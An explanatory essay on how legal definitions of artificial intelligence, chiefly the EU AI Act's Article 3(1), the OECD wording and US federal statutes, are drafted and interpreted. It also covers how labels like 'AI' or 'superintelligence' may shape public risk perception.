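# How definitions of artificial intelligence in law and popular usage shape risk perception

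## What a definition of AI does in law and in people's minds

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual name for machines that do things that would seem to require intelligence if a person did them. The lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, used nearly that wording and called it "blissfully circular". Researchers have never agreed on a much better definition. The vagueness has probably done little damage within the field, but it matters more in law and public debate. Under some statutes, a company owes duties only if its product counts as an "AI system". In ordinary speech, the name people hear for a machine may change what they picture and how dangerous they think it is.

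Clearview AI, an American company, makes facial recognition software trained on up to three billion images. Under the EU's AI Act, this software is an "AI system" because it infers from an input (a photograph) how to produce an output (a probable match). This matters because a tool outside the definition escapes most of the Act, while the heaviest fines, for prohibited practices, reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law blog Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025). Newspaper readers would just see "AI" in a headline. They would picture a machine that recognises their face, but would not learn what legal duties anyone has.

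When privacy regulators objected to the software, Clearview answered that its matching algorithm was a neutral backend model, separate from the database of faces, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026). The software was the same as in Clearview's other descriptions, but calling it "just a model" shifts attention from a product with customers to mathematics that contains no faces. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States and had to stop in the EU, Canada and Australia. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* attributes those outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case illustrates the argument but doesn't prove that it worked.

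### Two causal chains

Whether definitions of AI matter is really two questions, and they call for different evidence.

The wording of a legal definition of AI determines which systems a rule covers. The companies behind those systems then owe duties, such as testing or telling people that software made a decision about them, and these duties prevent some harm if companies carry them out. A lawyer can check whether a system is covered by comparing the definition with a description of the system. Finding out whether coverage changes what companies do takes compliance records, such as how many companies published an audit and how many decided that the rule did not apply to them. The effect of the duties on harm is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing covered systems with similar systems outside the rule, and companies that fall under a rule usually differ from the rest in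 other ways too.

A poor definition can hurt a bill before it becomes law. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was meant to govern "high-impact systems", but its drafters left that phrase to be defined in later regulations. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists the lack of a coherent definition among the key reasons the bill failed. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so the definition problem was at most one of several causes.

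A label for AI can affect what people picture, which affects how likely and how bad they think the harm is, and then which policies they support. Open survey questions can establish what people picture, but not whether the word causes the fear, since people who are already frightened may picture worse things. To test that, researchers need an experiment in which randomly assigned groups read the same text with one word changed. Any difference between the groups' responses is a *label effect*. Researchers can then test the step from fear to policy by asking the same people about regulation. The US administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence" since September 2026, which provides a much larger but rougher test, because public opinion about AI could have changed for many other reasons that autumn.

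The effects of a definition in law and in people's minds meet in the people who write and apply laws, because officials also picture something when they hear "AI". In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) surveyed AI researchers and read 40 policy documents. Of the definitions in the documents, 57% compared machines with human thought or behaviour, while 65% of 86 researchers preferred definitions about reasoning correctly or performing a specified task well. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

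Licence plate readers show how the mismatch can matter in practice. In a separate survey of 98 researchers, 80% agreed at least somewhat that automated plate readers are an AI technology, but earlier research on municipal technology found that government employees did not count them as AI. An official with that view could apply a new AI rule in good faith and leave the plate readers out.

Krafft and colleagues also worried, more broadly, that human-like definitions draw regulators' attention towards future machines and away from software already in use. The evidence for this is thinner, because they compared definitions and did not measure what regulators paid attention to. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested a similar idea and found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed just as alert to its present harms, as the University of Zurich reported. The premise that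 human-like machines lie in the future is also dated, since a machine that could converse on nearly any subject and write working programs was still hypothetical in 2019.

### Some vocabulary

An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. In *rule-based* software, a programmer writes the steps, such as refusing a loan if income is below a certain figure. *Learned* software is produced by training, in which a program adjusts many numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it. Many products combine both approaches. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. Some lawmakers use it as a stand-in for capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the finished product.

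An *AI model* is the trained mathematical object that turns inputs into outputs. An *AI system* is a product or service built from one or more models or sets of rules. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned the service over the personal data in the model's training set. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the service, while the data may already have affected the model. A Chinese court also distinguished between system and model when it convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the parts they had added had brought out the behaviour.

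The law has not settled the basic distinction between an AI system and an AI model. Sun and colleagues reviewed regulations, standards and academic papers and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which defined a model as part of a system.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

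### A name from 1955, and the AI effect

The term "artificial intelligence" is older than nearly all the software it now describes. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months of the next summer studying it at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) rests on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four men wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these that summer. McCarthy usually gets the credit for the term, but he did not claim the idea of thinking machines, which he described as old in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987).

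"Artificial intelligence" began as the name of an aim rather than a category of product that an inspector could recognise, and what counts as achieving that aim has changed. Chess was once a yardstick of intelligence. Computers played passable chess by the 1960s and beat the world's best player in 1997, and Scherer writes that people then concluded chess had not required intelligence after all. McCarthy complained about this pattern, known as the *AI effect*, saying that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". People may have changed the standard because a machine had met it or, on a more generous reading, they may have learned that chess can be played well without intelligence.

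A similar effect appears in law. According to Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025), the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude chess programs that rely solely on minimax, a method of searching through moves and countermoves for the best guaranteed result. Such programs were a showpiece of early AI research.

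The legal scholar Jonas Schuett notes in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) that the AI effect concerns what people generally call AI, and that a specific written definition need not change with it. But if a statute's definition stays the same while popular usage changes, officials and the public may, after some years, be using the same word for different sets of machines.

### Framing, dread and the unfamiliar

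Wording can change a judgement even when the facts stay the same, an effect psychologists call *framing*. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the safe programme would save 200 people, and 72% chose it. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and 22% chose it.

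Framing effects show that words can matter, and the work of Paul Slovic and colleagues is the best starting point for working out which words are likely to frighten people. In *Rating the Risks*, they asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a civic club and risk experts to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths per year. Lay ratings did so only moderately, most notably for nuclear power, which the League members and students ranked first and the experts thought much less risky. Lay people were thinking about disasters. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, while the official reactor study of the time estimated 3,300 prompt deaths from the worst credible accident.

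The participants also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether they can control it. They rated nuclear power at or near the worst extreme on all nine. X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, seemed more familiar, more voluntary and less dreadful. Ratings of dread and deadliness, combined with people's own guesses about deaths, predicted the risk judgements of the League members and the students almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' judgements. Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) popularised two underlying factors, *dread* (uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal) and *the unknown* (new, unobservable, slow to show its harm). Dread is a much better predictor of lay people's risk judgements than the unknown.

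Applying this to AI calls for caution for two reasons. First, the factors depend somewhat on what people rate. In *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, 973 participants rated consumer products, and the analysis gave three dimensions: benefits (which included familiarity), dread and individual responsibility. Second, nuclear power and X-rays are different technologies, so the contrast between them doesn't test the effect of a name alone. Surveys in this tradition do rely heavily on names, though. The Basel Risk Norms, introduced in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, consist of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including "artificial intelligence", vaccination and nuclear energy.

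The following claims about the vocabulary of AI are predictions, not yet findings. "Algorithm" should get the mildest reaction, because it is a dull mathematical word that suggests neither catastrophe nor loss of control. "AI" should worry people more. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) starts from the premise, drawn from Slovic's theory, that AI is high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. "Superintelligence" should worry people most, since the word strongly suggests something that humans can't control and that nobody has lived with. Support for strict rules should rise in the same order. The gaps should shrink when readers also get a full description of the system, because they can then base their judgment on something better than a name.

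The order could easily be wrong. People tend to judge useful technologies safer, and "AI" may well sound more useful than "algorithm". *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this link between usefulness and perceived safety in fields from gene technology to nuclear energy. Familiarity also reduces dread. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has less reason to find "AI" strange, and a government that calls its spam filters superintelligent may make that word less frightening too. The AI effect works against this. If people stop calling systems "AI" once they become familiar, the term keeps referring to whatever is newest.

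A label effect also isn't necessarily a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman's two groups had the same facts, but a reader who sees "superintelligence" instead of "algorithm" has some reason to infer that the machine is more capable.

### What a good legal definition would need

A definition is *over-inclusive* if it covers things the rule was not meant for, and *under-inclusive* if it misses things the rule was meant for. Scherer found that a popular definition of AI, as machines that act rationally, has both faults. Chess programs and video-game opponents act rationally within their rules and endanger nobody, while a program that acts irrationally may be dangerous because its irrationality makes it unpredictable. Defining AI by its goals is no better, because even a stamping machine has a goal if a goal is just an end that someone can state.

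Schuett turned such complaints into a list of requirements for legal definitions. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, or under-inclusive, because the rule would then be ineffective. It must be precise and understandable, since people have a right to know what the law demands of them. It should also be practicable, so that officials can apply it easily with the information they normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. Schuett then scored existing definitions of AI and three alternatives: defining the technical approach (how developers make a system), the application (what people use it for) or the capability (what it can do).

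| Does it meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Based on these scores, Schuett advises lawmakers not to use "AI" to set a law's scope, but to start from the risks they want to reduce and combine elements, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answers. Schuett thought the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act already worked much like this, because it relied on a list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses. The term "AI" was an "empty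 shell", presumably there for communication, which would mean the drafters kept it for its effect on readers.

Courts already interpret many vague words, but Schuett argues that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving its meaning to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. That seems fair. Under-inclusion is a bigger problem, because every alternative in the table fails on it, and combining elements makes it worse by adding conditions that exclude more systems. The example rule would not cover a police force whose supplier trained its face recognition by some other method, even though the risk to the people it misidentifies would be the same. For similar reasons, Sun and colleagues, who also drew up criteria for legal definitions, want them to be technology-neutral, describing what a system does and not how it does it. But precision and durability seem to trade off, whoever drafts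 the definition. When Sun and colleagues needed a definition that regulators could apply, they wrote one for a single technique, neural networks, and conceded that it was narrower and less future-proof than their general one.

The checklist is even harder to apply to AGI. Listing applications makes little sense for a system meant to be general, nobody knows which technical approach will produce it, and Schuett doubts that anyone can define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute. Schuett proposes defining capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he words as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that definition also covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

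Lawmakers have since found more ways to bring AI systems into a law's scope. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal definitions of general-purpose AI by the method they use: a written description, a numerical threshold such as training compute, the context of use, the kind of content a system produces, or formal designation by a public authority. Designation has no counterpart in Schuett's scheme. It is very precise, because an official names the system, but it covers no system until the official acts.

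## The European Union and OECD definitions, element by element

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" in one sentence of just over fifty words. Most of the wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, which drafted its definition for a set of voluntary principles. In the EU, the same wording helps determine which companies face fines.

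### The seven elements

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, splits the definition into seven elements in its guidelines, and most of them exclude very little. The first, "machine-based", covers anything that computes. The Commission includes quantum computers, and even biological systems that provide computing power.

The second element is that the system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which means some independence from human involvement. This excludes only systems that a person controls manually throughout. A program has enough autonomy if it works out a recommendation by itself from figures a clerk types in.

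Third, the system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may learn while in use, so that the same input can later give a different output. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the phrase doesn't exclude any system. A chatbot whose developer froze its parameters before release is as much an AI system as a voice recogniser that adapts to its owner's accent.

The system must also have "explicit or implicit objectives". A developer writes an explicit objective into the code, for instance as a quantity to minimise. An observer has to infer an implicit one from the system's behaviour or training data. Almost any working program seems to have an objective in this sense, which is the complaint Scherer made about goal-based definitions with the example of the stamping machine. The Commission separates objectives from the "intended purpose", the use that the provider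 has in mind. An office assistant's objective may be to answer questions about documents accurately, while its purpose is to help one department with certain tasks.

Two more elements concern the system's outputs, which are described as "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" and which "can influence physical or virtual environments". A recruitment tool that suggests a candidate makes a recommendation. If the employer's software acts on the suggestion automatically, the Commission calls the output a decision. Environments include robot arms and data flows, so nearly any useful output influences one.

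An ordinary billing program passes all six of these tests. It runs on a machine, works without supervision, has an obvious objective and produces a number that affects somebody's bank account. Only the remaining element, that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", can exclude it from the definition. The Commission calls this capability a "key, indispensable condition".

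### What it means to infer

The Act explains "infer" in Recital 12, one of the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that precede the articles of an EU law. The capability to infer covers both obtaining outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". A spam filter does both. Developers build it by feeding it emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, from which it derives a model of what spam looks like. In use, it applies the model to new emails. The European Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, so whether a system meets this part of the definition depends on the technique developers used to build it.

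Recital 12 names two families of techniques. *Machine learning* approaches learn from data, while *logic- and knowledge-based* approaches start from knowledge that people have encoded. Early medical expert systems, for example, combined rules based on specialists' knowledge to draw a conclusion from a patient's symptoms. But the recital also excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", even though people defined all the rules in those expert systems too.

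Data Protection Report regards this as a contradiction, and it is at least close to one. A defender could reply that an expert system chains rules together to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, whereas a billing program carries out steps its programmers set out. But a complicated billing program also chains rules, and the recital does not specify how much chaining is enough.

The OECD uses the same phrase but explains it differently. In a post on its 2023 revision, the OECD says a system infers how to generate outputs when it computes an output by running its input through one or more models. An image recogniser does this each time it passes the pixels of a photograph through its network. This happens when the system is in use, after it has been built, and it is a much easier test to pass.

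The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for AI, defines inference even more loosely, as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", where a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. A program that applies one hand-written rule to one fact seems to infer in this sense, although recital 12 is meant to exclude such programs. The Commission nevertheless sees no conflict between the ISO definition and the recital. The standard's definition of an AI system, from 2022, does not use the word "infers" and refers to an engineered system that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives".

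### How the text changed

The Commission's first draft of the Act, proposed in April 2021, defined an AI system as software "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I". The Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) reproduces this wording. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

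Salvatore Scalzo of the Commission said the aim was to cover all AI, including traditional symbolic programs, and that the list was there to provide legal certainty. According to the proposal's text on EU Monitor, the Commission would keep the list current through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself. The list included statistical approaches, and taking an average is one, so even a simple sales forecast based on an average would very likely have counted as AI.

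Member state governments, meeting in the Council, wanted clearer criteria for telling AI from simpler software, according to the European Commission's *Council of EU* notice. In December 2022 they dropped the statistical entry from the list of techniques and kept the other two. They also required a system to have "elements of autonomy" and to infer how to achieve its objectives, as the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor reported. They moved the techniques from the annex into an article of the Act, so the Commission could no longer change the definition by itself, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*.

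In June 2023 the European Parliament dropped the techniques from its definition. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *European Parliament's Negotiation Position on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) describes the change as aligning with the OECD. Parliament's version covered any machine-based system that has some autonomy and can generate outputs, and it did not contain the word "infers".

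Lawyers disagreed about whether this made the definition narrower or broader. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Substantial Changes Proposed to EU AI Act* describes it as narrower than the Commission's and as what conservative groups in Parliament had wanted. Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* calls the same wording "much broader" than earlier drafts. The second view seems right, because the billing program meets every condition in Parliament's text but falls outside the 2021 annex unless someone stretches "logic-based" to fit it.

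The final Act has the Council's "infers" and, like Parliament's version, no techniques in the article itself. The two families survive in recital 12.

| Text | Named techniques | "Infers" | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | None | No | Human-defined | "Varying levels" |
| Commission, April 2021 | Three groups, in an annex | No | Human-defined | Not mentioned |
| Council, December 2022 | Two groups, in the article | Yes | A given set | "Elements of autonomy" |
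| Parliament, June 2023 | None | No | Explicit or implicit | "Varying levels" |
| OECD, November 2023 | None | Yes | Explicit or implicit | Systems vary |
| AI Act, 2024 | Two groups, in recital 12 only | Yes | Explicit or implicit | "Varying levels" |

### The OECD's two versions

The OECD's 2019 definition described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the member countries removed "human-defined". The OECD explains the change with the example of ChatGPT, whose objectives nobody explicitly programmed. It acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of its answers steer the training. This may be the most important change for advanced AI. Read strictly, the 2019 wording excluded machines that pursue objectives no human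 defined, which are roughly the machines people have in mind when they worry about losing control of AI.

The OECD's other edits were smaller. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, though it considers text and images to be predictions, recommendations or decisions anyway. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real, in the sense that they accept a system's actions and return inputs. It used "infers, from the input it receives" to stress the role of input, including rules and data. It added adaptiveness because some systems, such as recommender systems, keep changing after release.

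The OECD also wanted to match the rules then under discussion in the EU and Japan. The EU and the OECD seem to have borrowed from each other. Parliament had followed the OECD that spring, and "infers" had appeared in the Council's text eleven months before the OECD's.

The OECD definition covers autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate second sentence, as ways in which AI systems vary. The EU put both into its single-sentence definition, and the Commission now treats autonomy as a necessary condition. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, kept the OECD's two sentences in its 2024 convention on AI. A system with almost no autonomy is therefore more likely to count as AI under the convention than under the EU's AI Act.

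The OECD (2024) followed up with an explanatory memorandum, from which the Commission took the distinction between a building phase and a use phase. According to the memorandum's summary, the definition is meant to set out what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation", meaning the OECD's principles, which are not legally binding. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for policymakers, starts from the assumption that no single definition is correct and that the choice depends on context. The history of "infers" is a fair illustration. A vague verb does little harm in a statement of principles, and a common definition helps companies that sell in many countries, but those companies need to know what the verb means once a law attaches fines to it.

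### What the Commission's guidelines leave out

In guidelines approved in draft in February 2025 and adopted on 29 July, the European Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even though some of them infer "in a narrow manner".

Basic data processing is the least controversial exclusion. It covers software that follows explicit instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, such as a program that searches a database for everyone who bought a certain product last month. An ordinary spreadsheet is also excluded, and so is a dashboard that charts sales by region, because it does not recommend how to improve sales.

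*Classical heuristics* are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission puts the minimax chess program in this category because it can assess a position without having learned from data.

Simple prediction systems do no better than a basic statistical rule. The Commission's examples include using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's, and using the mean of past waiting times to estimate how long a customer will wait for support.

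The fourth group consists of systems for improving mathematical optimisation, some of which use machine learning quite heavily. In one example, a learned model approximates turbulence and cloud physics to speed up a weather simulation. In another, a satellite operator predicts network traffic to allocate bandwidth. The Commission argues that the learning only improves the computational performance of an established method, and does not adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way".

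The general basis for the exclusions is recital 12, which requires the definition to distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems". The Commission rejects both a mechanical test and an exhaustive list because AI systems are too varied and the technology changes too fast. It also points out that the Act imposes no duties on the vast majority of AI systems. The Act bans certain practices, imposes duties on high-risk systems and on a limited set subject to transparency rules, and regulates general-purpose AI models separately. An over-inclusive definition therefore does less damage than it would in a law that imposed the same duties on all AI.

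Data Protection Report's lawyers could not find an underlying logic in the February draft's examples. They thought the Commission was excluding "basic" rules and including complex ones, regardless of who wrote them, without drawing a clear line between the two. The final version has the same problem, and its examples conflict with other parts of the guidelines. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI, yet minimax is a search method. It also says that heuristic methods may lack adaptability, although by its own account a system need not adapt to be AI.

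The Commission's strangest rule is the one for simple predictions, which excludes all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. Taken literally, the rule would put a large neural network outside the Act if its forecasts were no better than an average, so a bad AI system would be exempt from duties that apply to a good one. The Commission almost certainly did not intend this, since its examples are all simple averages and similar baselines.

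How long a system has been in use is also a poor guide to whether it is AI. The Commission suggests that a system probably does only basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". This comes close to writing the AI effect into law, because today's image classifiers will one day have been in use for many years too.

### Credit scoring by regression

The exclusions matter most where they meet the Act's own list of high-risk uses. Annex III of the final Act, which has nothing to do with the old list of techniques, includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. Many lenders do this with *logistic regression*. The lender takes facts about an applicant (x₁, x₂ and so on, such as income and missed payments), multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a probability of default:

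p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

A program finds the constant and the weights that best fit the records of past borrowers who did or did not repay. This is supervised learning, which the European Commission counts among the techniques that enable a system to infer. The other six elements do not exclude the scoring system either. The score is a prediction, the software produces it without anyone specifying it, and it can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage.

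The Commission's guidelines, however, may put regression outside the definition. They exclude systems "used to improve mathematical optimisation or to accelerate and approximate" established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Data Protection Report reads this as suggesting that regression itself could fall out of scope, and expected the financial industry to welcome the exclusion because lenders and insurers use regression so widely. It said the exclusion could be "hugely impactful" if it survived into the final guidelines, which it did.

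A narrower reading fits the words better. The sentence is about systems that speed up or improve a method, as in the weather and satellite examples, whereas a credit scorecard uses regression to judge people. On this reading, most scorecards remain within the definition. The wider reading has some support, since the Commission goes on to say that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and the Council had deliberately removed statistical approaches from the definition in 2022. But regression was in two of the original three groups, as a statistical method and as a form of machine learning, so deleting one group did not settle whether regression was excluded.

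Whether the wider reading would be good policy depends on the risk being considered. The European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency among the risks specific to AI. A plain regression with a few dozen weights does well on most of these, because an inspector can read the weights and work out what the model will do, but it does no better on bias. If past lending was unfair, the weights can reproduce the unfairness, and the harm to a rejected applicant is the same whichever technique the lender used. Under the narrower reading, two lenders could reject the same person for the same reason, and only the one with the newer software would owe duties under the Act.

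Such an applicant would still have some safeguards under data protection law. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* recounts the SCHUFA judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That test applies whether or not the score comes from AI.

A lender that relies on the wider reading takes a risk, because the guidelines are not binding and national authorities and courts may disagree. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Data Protection Report advises companies to ask first whether a tool's use is on the high-risk list, and only then whether the tool might not be AI. It suggests that the second question may not be worth asking for prohibited practices, since they probably break other laws too.

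### Amendments and court cases

No lender has had to test its reading yet, because the European Union postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did so in the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, which also extended a grace period for older systems. If one unit of a high-risk system was lawfully on the market before the cut-off date, the provider can keep selling that type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

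The Omnibus does not change Article 3(1). It changes only one of the Act's existing definitions, that of a "safety component", and adds two for company sizes. The new wording covers parts whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. This affects whether AI inside a product is high-risk, but not whether it is AI. The Omnibus also brings back a list of techniques for a limited purpose. It introduces codes for types of AI technology so that authorities can check whether the bodies that certify AI systems are competent to assess each type.

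In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the European Commission promised to update the guidelines in the light of experience, but its notice still listed no revised version in May 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, new drafts that appeared around the time of the Omnibus cover high-risk classification and transparency rather than the definition. National regulators seem to be using the existing text. Germany's federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the seven elements to companies, along with the warning that the guidelines are not binding.

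Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and it received its first questions about the Act from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria in November 2024. In case C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel was suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Yettel's automatic fee calculation was an automated decision system under Article 86(1) (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). Article 86(1) gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems.

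The Bulgarian court referred 17 questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). Several cite an "Article 3(1)", but it is from one of two consumer protection directives, not the AI Act, and none asks what an AI system is. This omission is odd because software that calculates a phone bill from a tariff may well be the kind of program that recital 12 excludes, in which case Article 86 would not apply. The court described invoices as generated by "artificial intelligence or another automated system" without distinguishing between the two.

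The same court sent a second set of questions in the dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected them that December as manifestly inadmissible, citing insufficient information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

A third reference from Sofia, C-245/25, bears more directly on the definition and was still pending in August 2026. It concerns two insurers and an expert witness who used software to prepare a report. The first question is whether a high-risk AI system includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". To answer it fully, the Court of Justice would have to decide whether "elements" are enough.

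The Court may not need to decide what "infers" means. The high-risk category covers systems used by judicial authorities or on their behalf, and EU Law Radar notes that an expert witness is not a judicial authority, so on a literal reading the software falls outside the category whether or not it is AI. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, also doubts that either C-806/24 or C-245/25 can succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet".

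## The United States and Chinese definitions, and four systems tested under each

US federal law has two main definitions of AI. In January 2025 the president adopted one of them in an executive order, and ten weeks later the White House budget office used the other in a memorandum issued under that order. Chinese regulators have defined the particular services they want to control, and have mostly avoided defining AI itself.

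### Two definitions in one government

Members of Congress had mentioned AI in bills since the 1970s, but they did not define it in a statute until 2018, according to Garcia and Tursman. That first definition is section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It lists five things that AI "includes":

1. a system that works in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience
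2. a system that handles tasks calling for "human-like" abilities, such as perception, planning or communication
3. a system "designed to think or act like a human", such as a neural network
4. a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
5. a system "designed to act rationally", such as a robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals

A system has to fit only one of these descriptions. The technology policy analyst Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, warns that "approximating a cognitive task" could cover basic statistical models and rule-based programs. The statute also gives neural networks as an example of systems designed to think like a human, although a neural network that predicts when a truck engine will fail isn't designed to do that in any obvious sense.

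The definition makes more sense when read as it was originally meant to be used, to help the Defense Department coordinate and fund its AI work. An over-inclusive definition does limited damage there. The main danger, as Dalton notes, is that someone relabels ordinary software as AI to get money. Congress also may not have expected the wording to last. Section 238 required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 2019, and that November the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reported that the government still had no official one.

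Congress defined AI again in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), the chapter that coordinates AI research, defines AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress took this almost word for word from the OECD's 2019 text and added a second sentence on how such systems work. They perceive an environment, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

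The added sentence partly serves the same purpose as "infers" in the EU definition. Credit-scoring software turns records of past loans into a set of weights, which is automated abstraction into a model, whereas in a billing program a person did the abstracting and typed in the result. The statute doesn't spell out this distinction, but it is hard to see what else "in an automated manner" would exclude.

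The OECD dropped "human-defined" from its definition in 2023, but Congress did not follow. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a copy of the statute from August 2026, still has the 2021 wording. Nathan Walker, who analysed the Act for Aspen Digital's handbook, objects that AI agents increasingly set their own aims. A lawyer could answer that an agent still has a human-defined objective if a person gave it the overall task. Walker's proposed amendment would expand the phrase to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". Neither version clearly covers a system whose goals nobody gave it, even indirectly. This gap is probably small in practice, because such a system would usually also be carrying out somebody's instructions.

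The statute also leaves out "content", which the OECD added for generative AI. Walker thinks the definition covers generative AI anyway, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI supports Walker's reading. It adopted the definition in 9401(3) and then defined generative AI as a class of AI models, which would make little sense if the order's drafters thought the statute excluded generative AI.

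Congress meant the 2021 definition to unify federal usage, and Walker counts six executive orders from Biden and Trump that adopted it. But in 2022 Congress went back to section 238(g) in the Advancing American AI Act, which requires agencies to list their uses of AI. Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) adopted the 2021 definition, 9401(3), and required the Office of Management and Budget to revise its instructions to agencies, but the revised memorandum defines AI by section 238(g).

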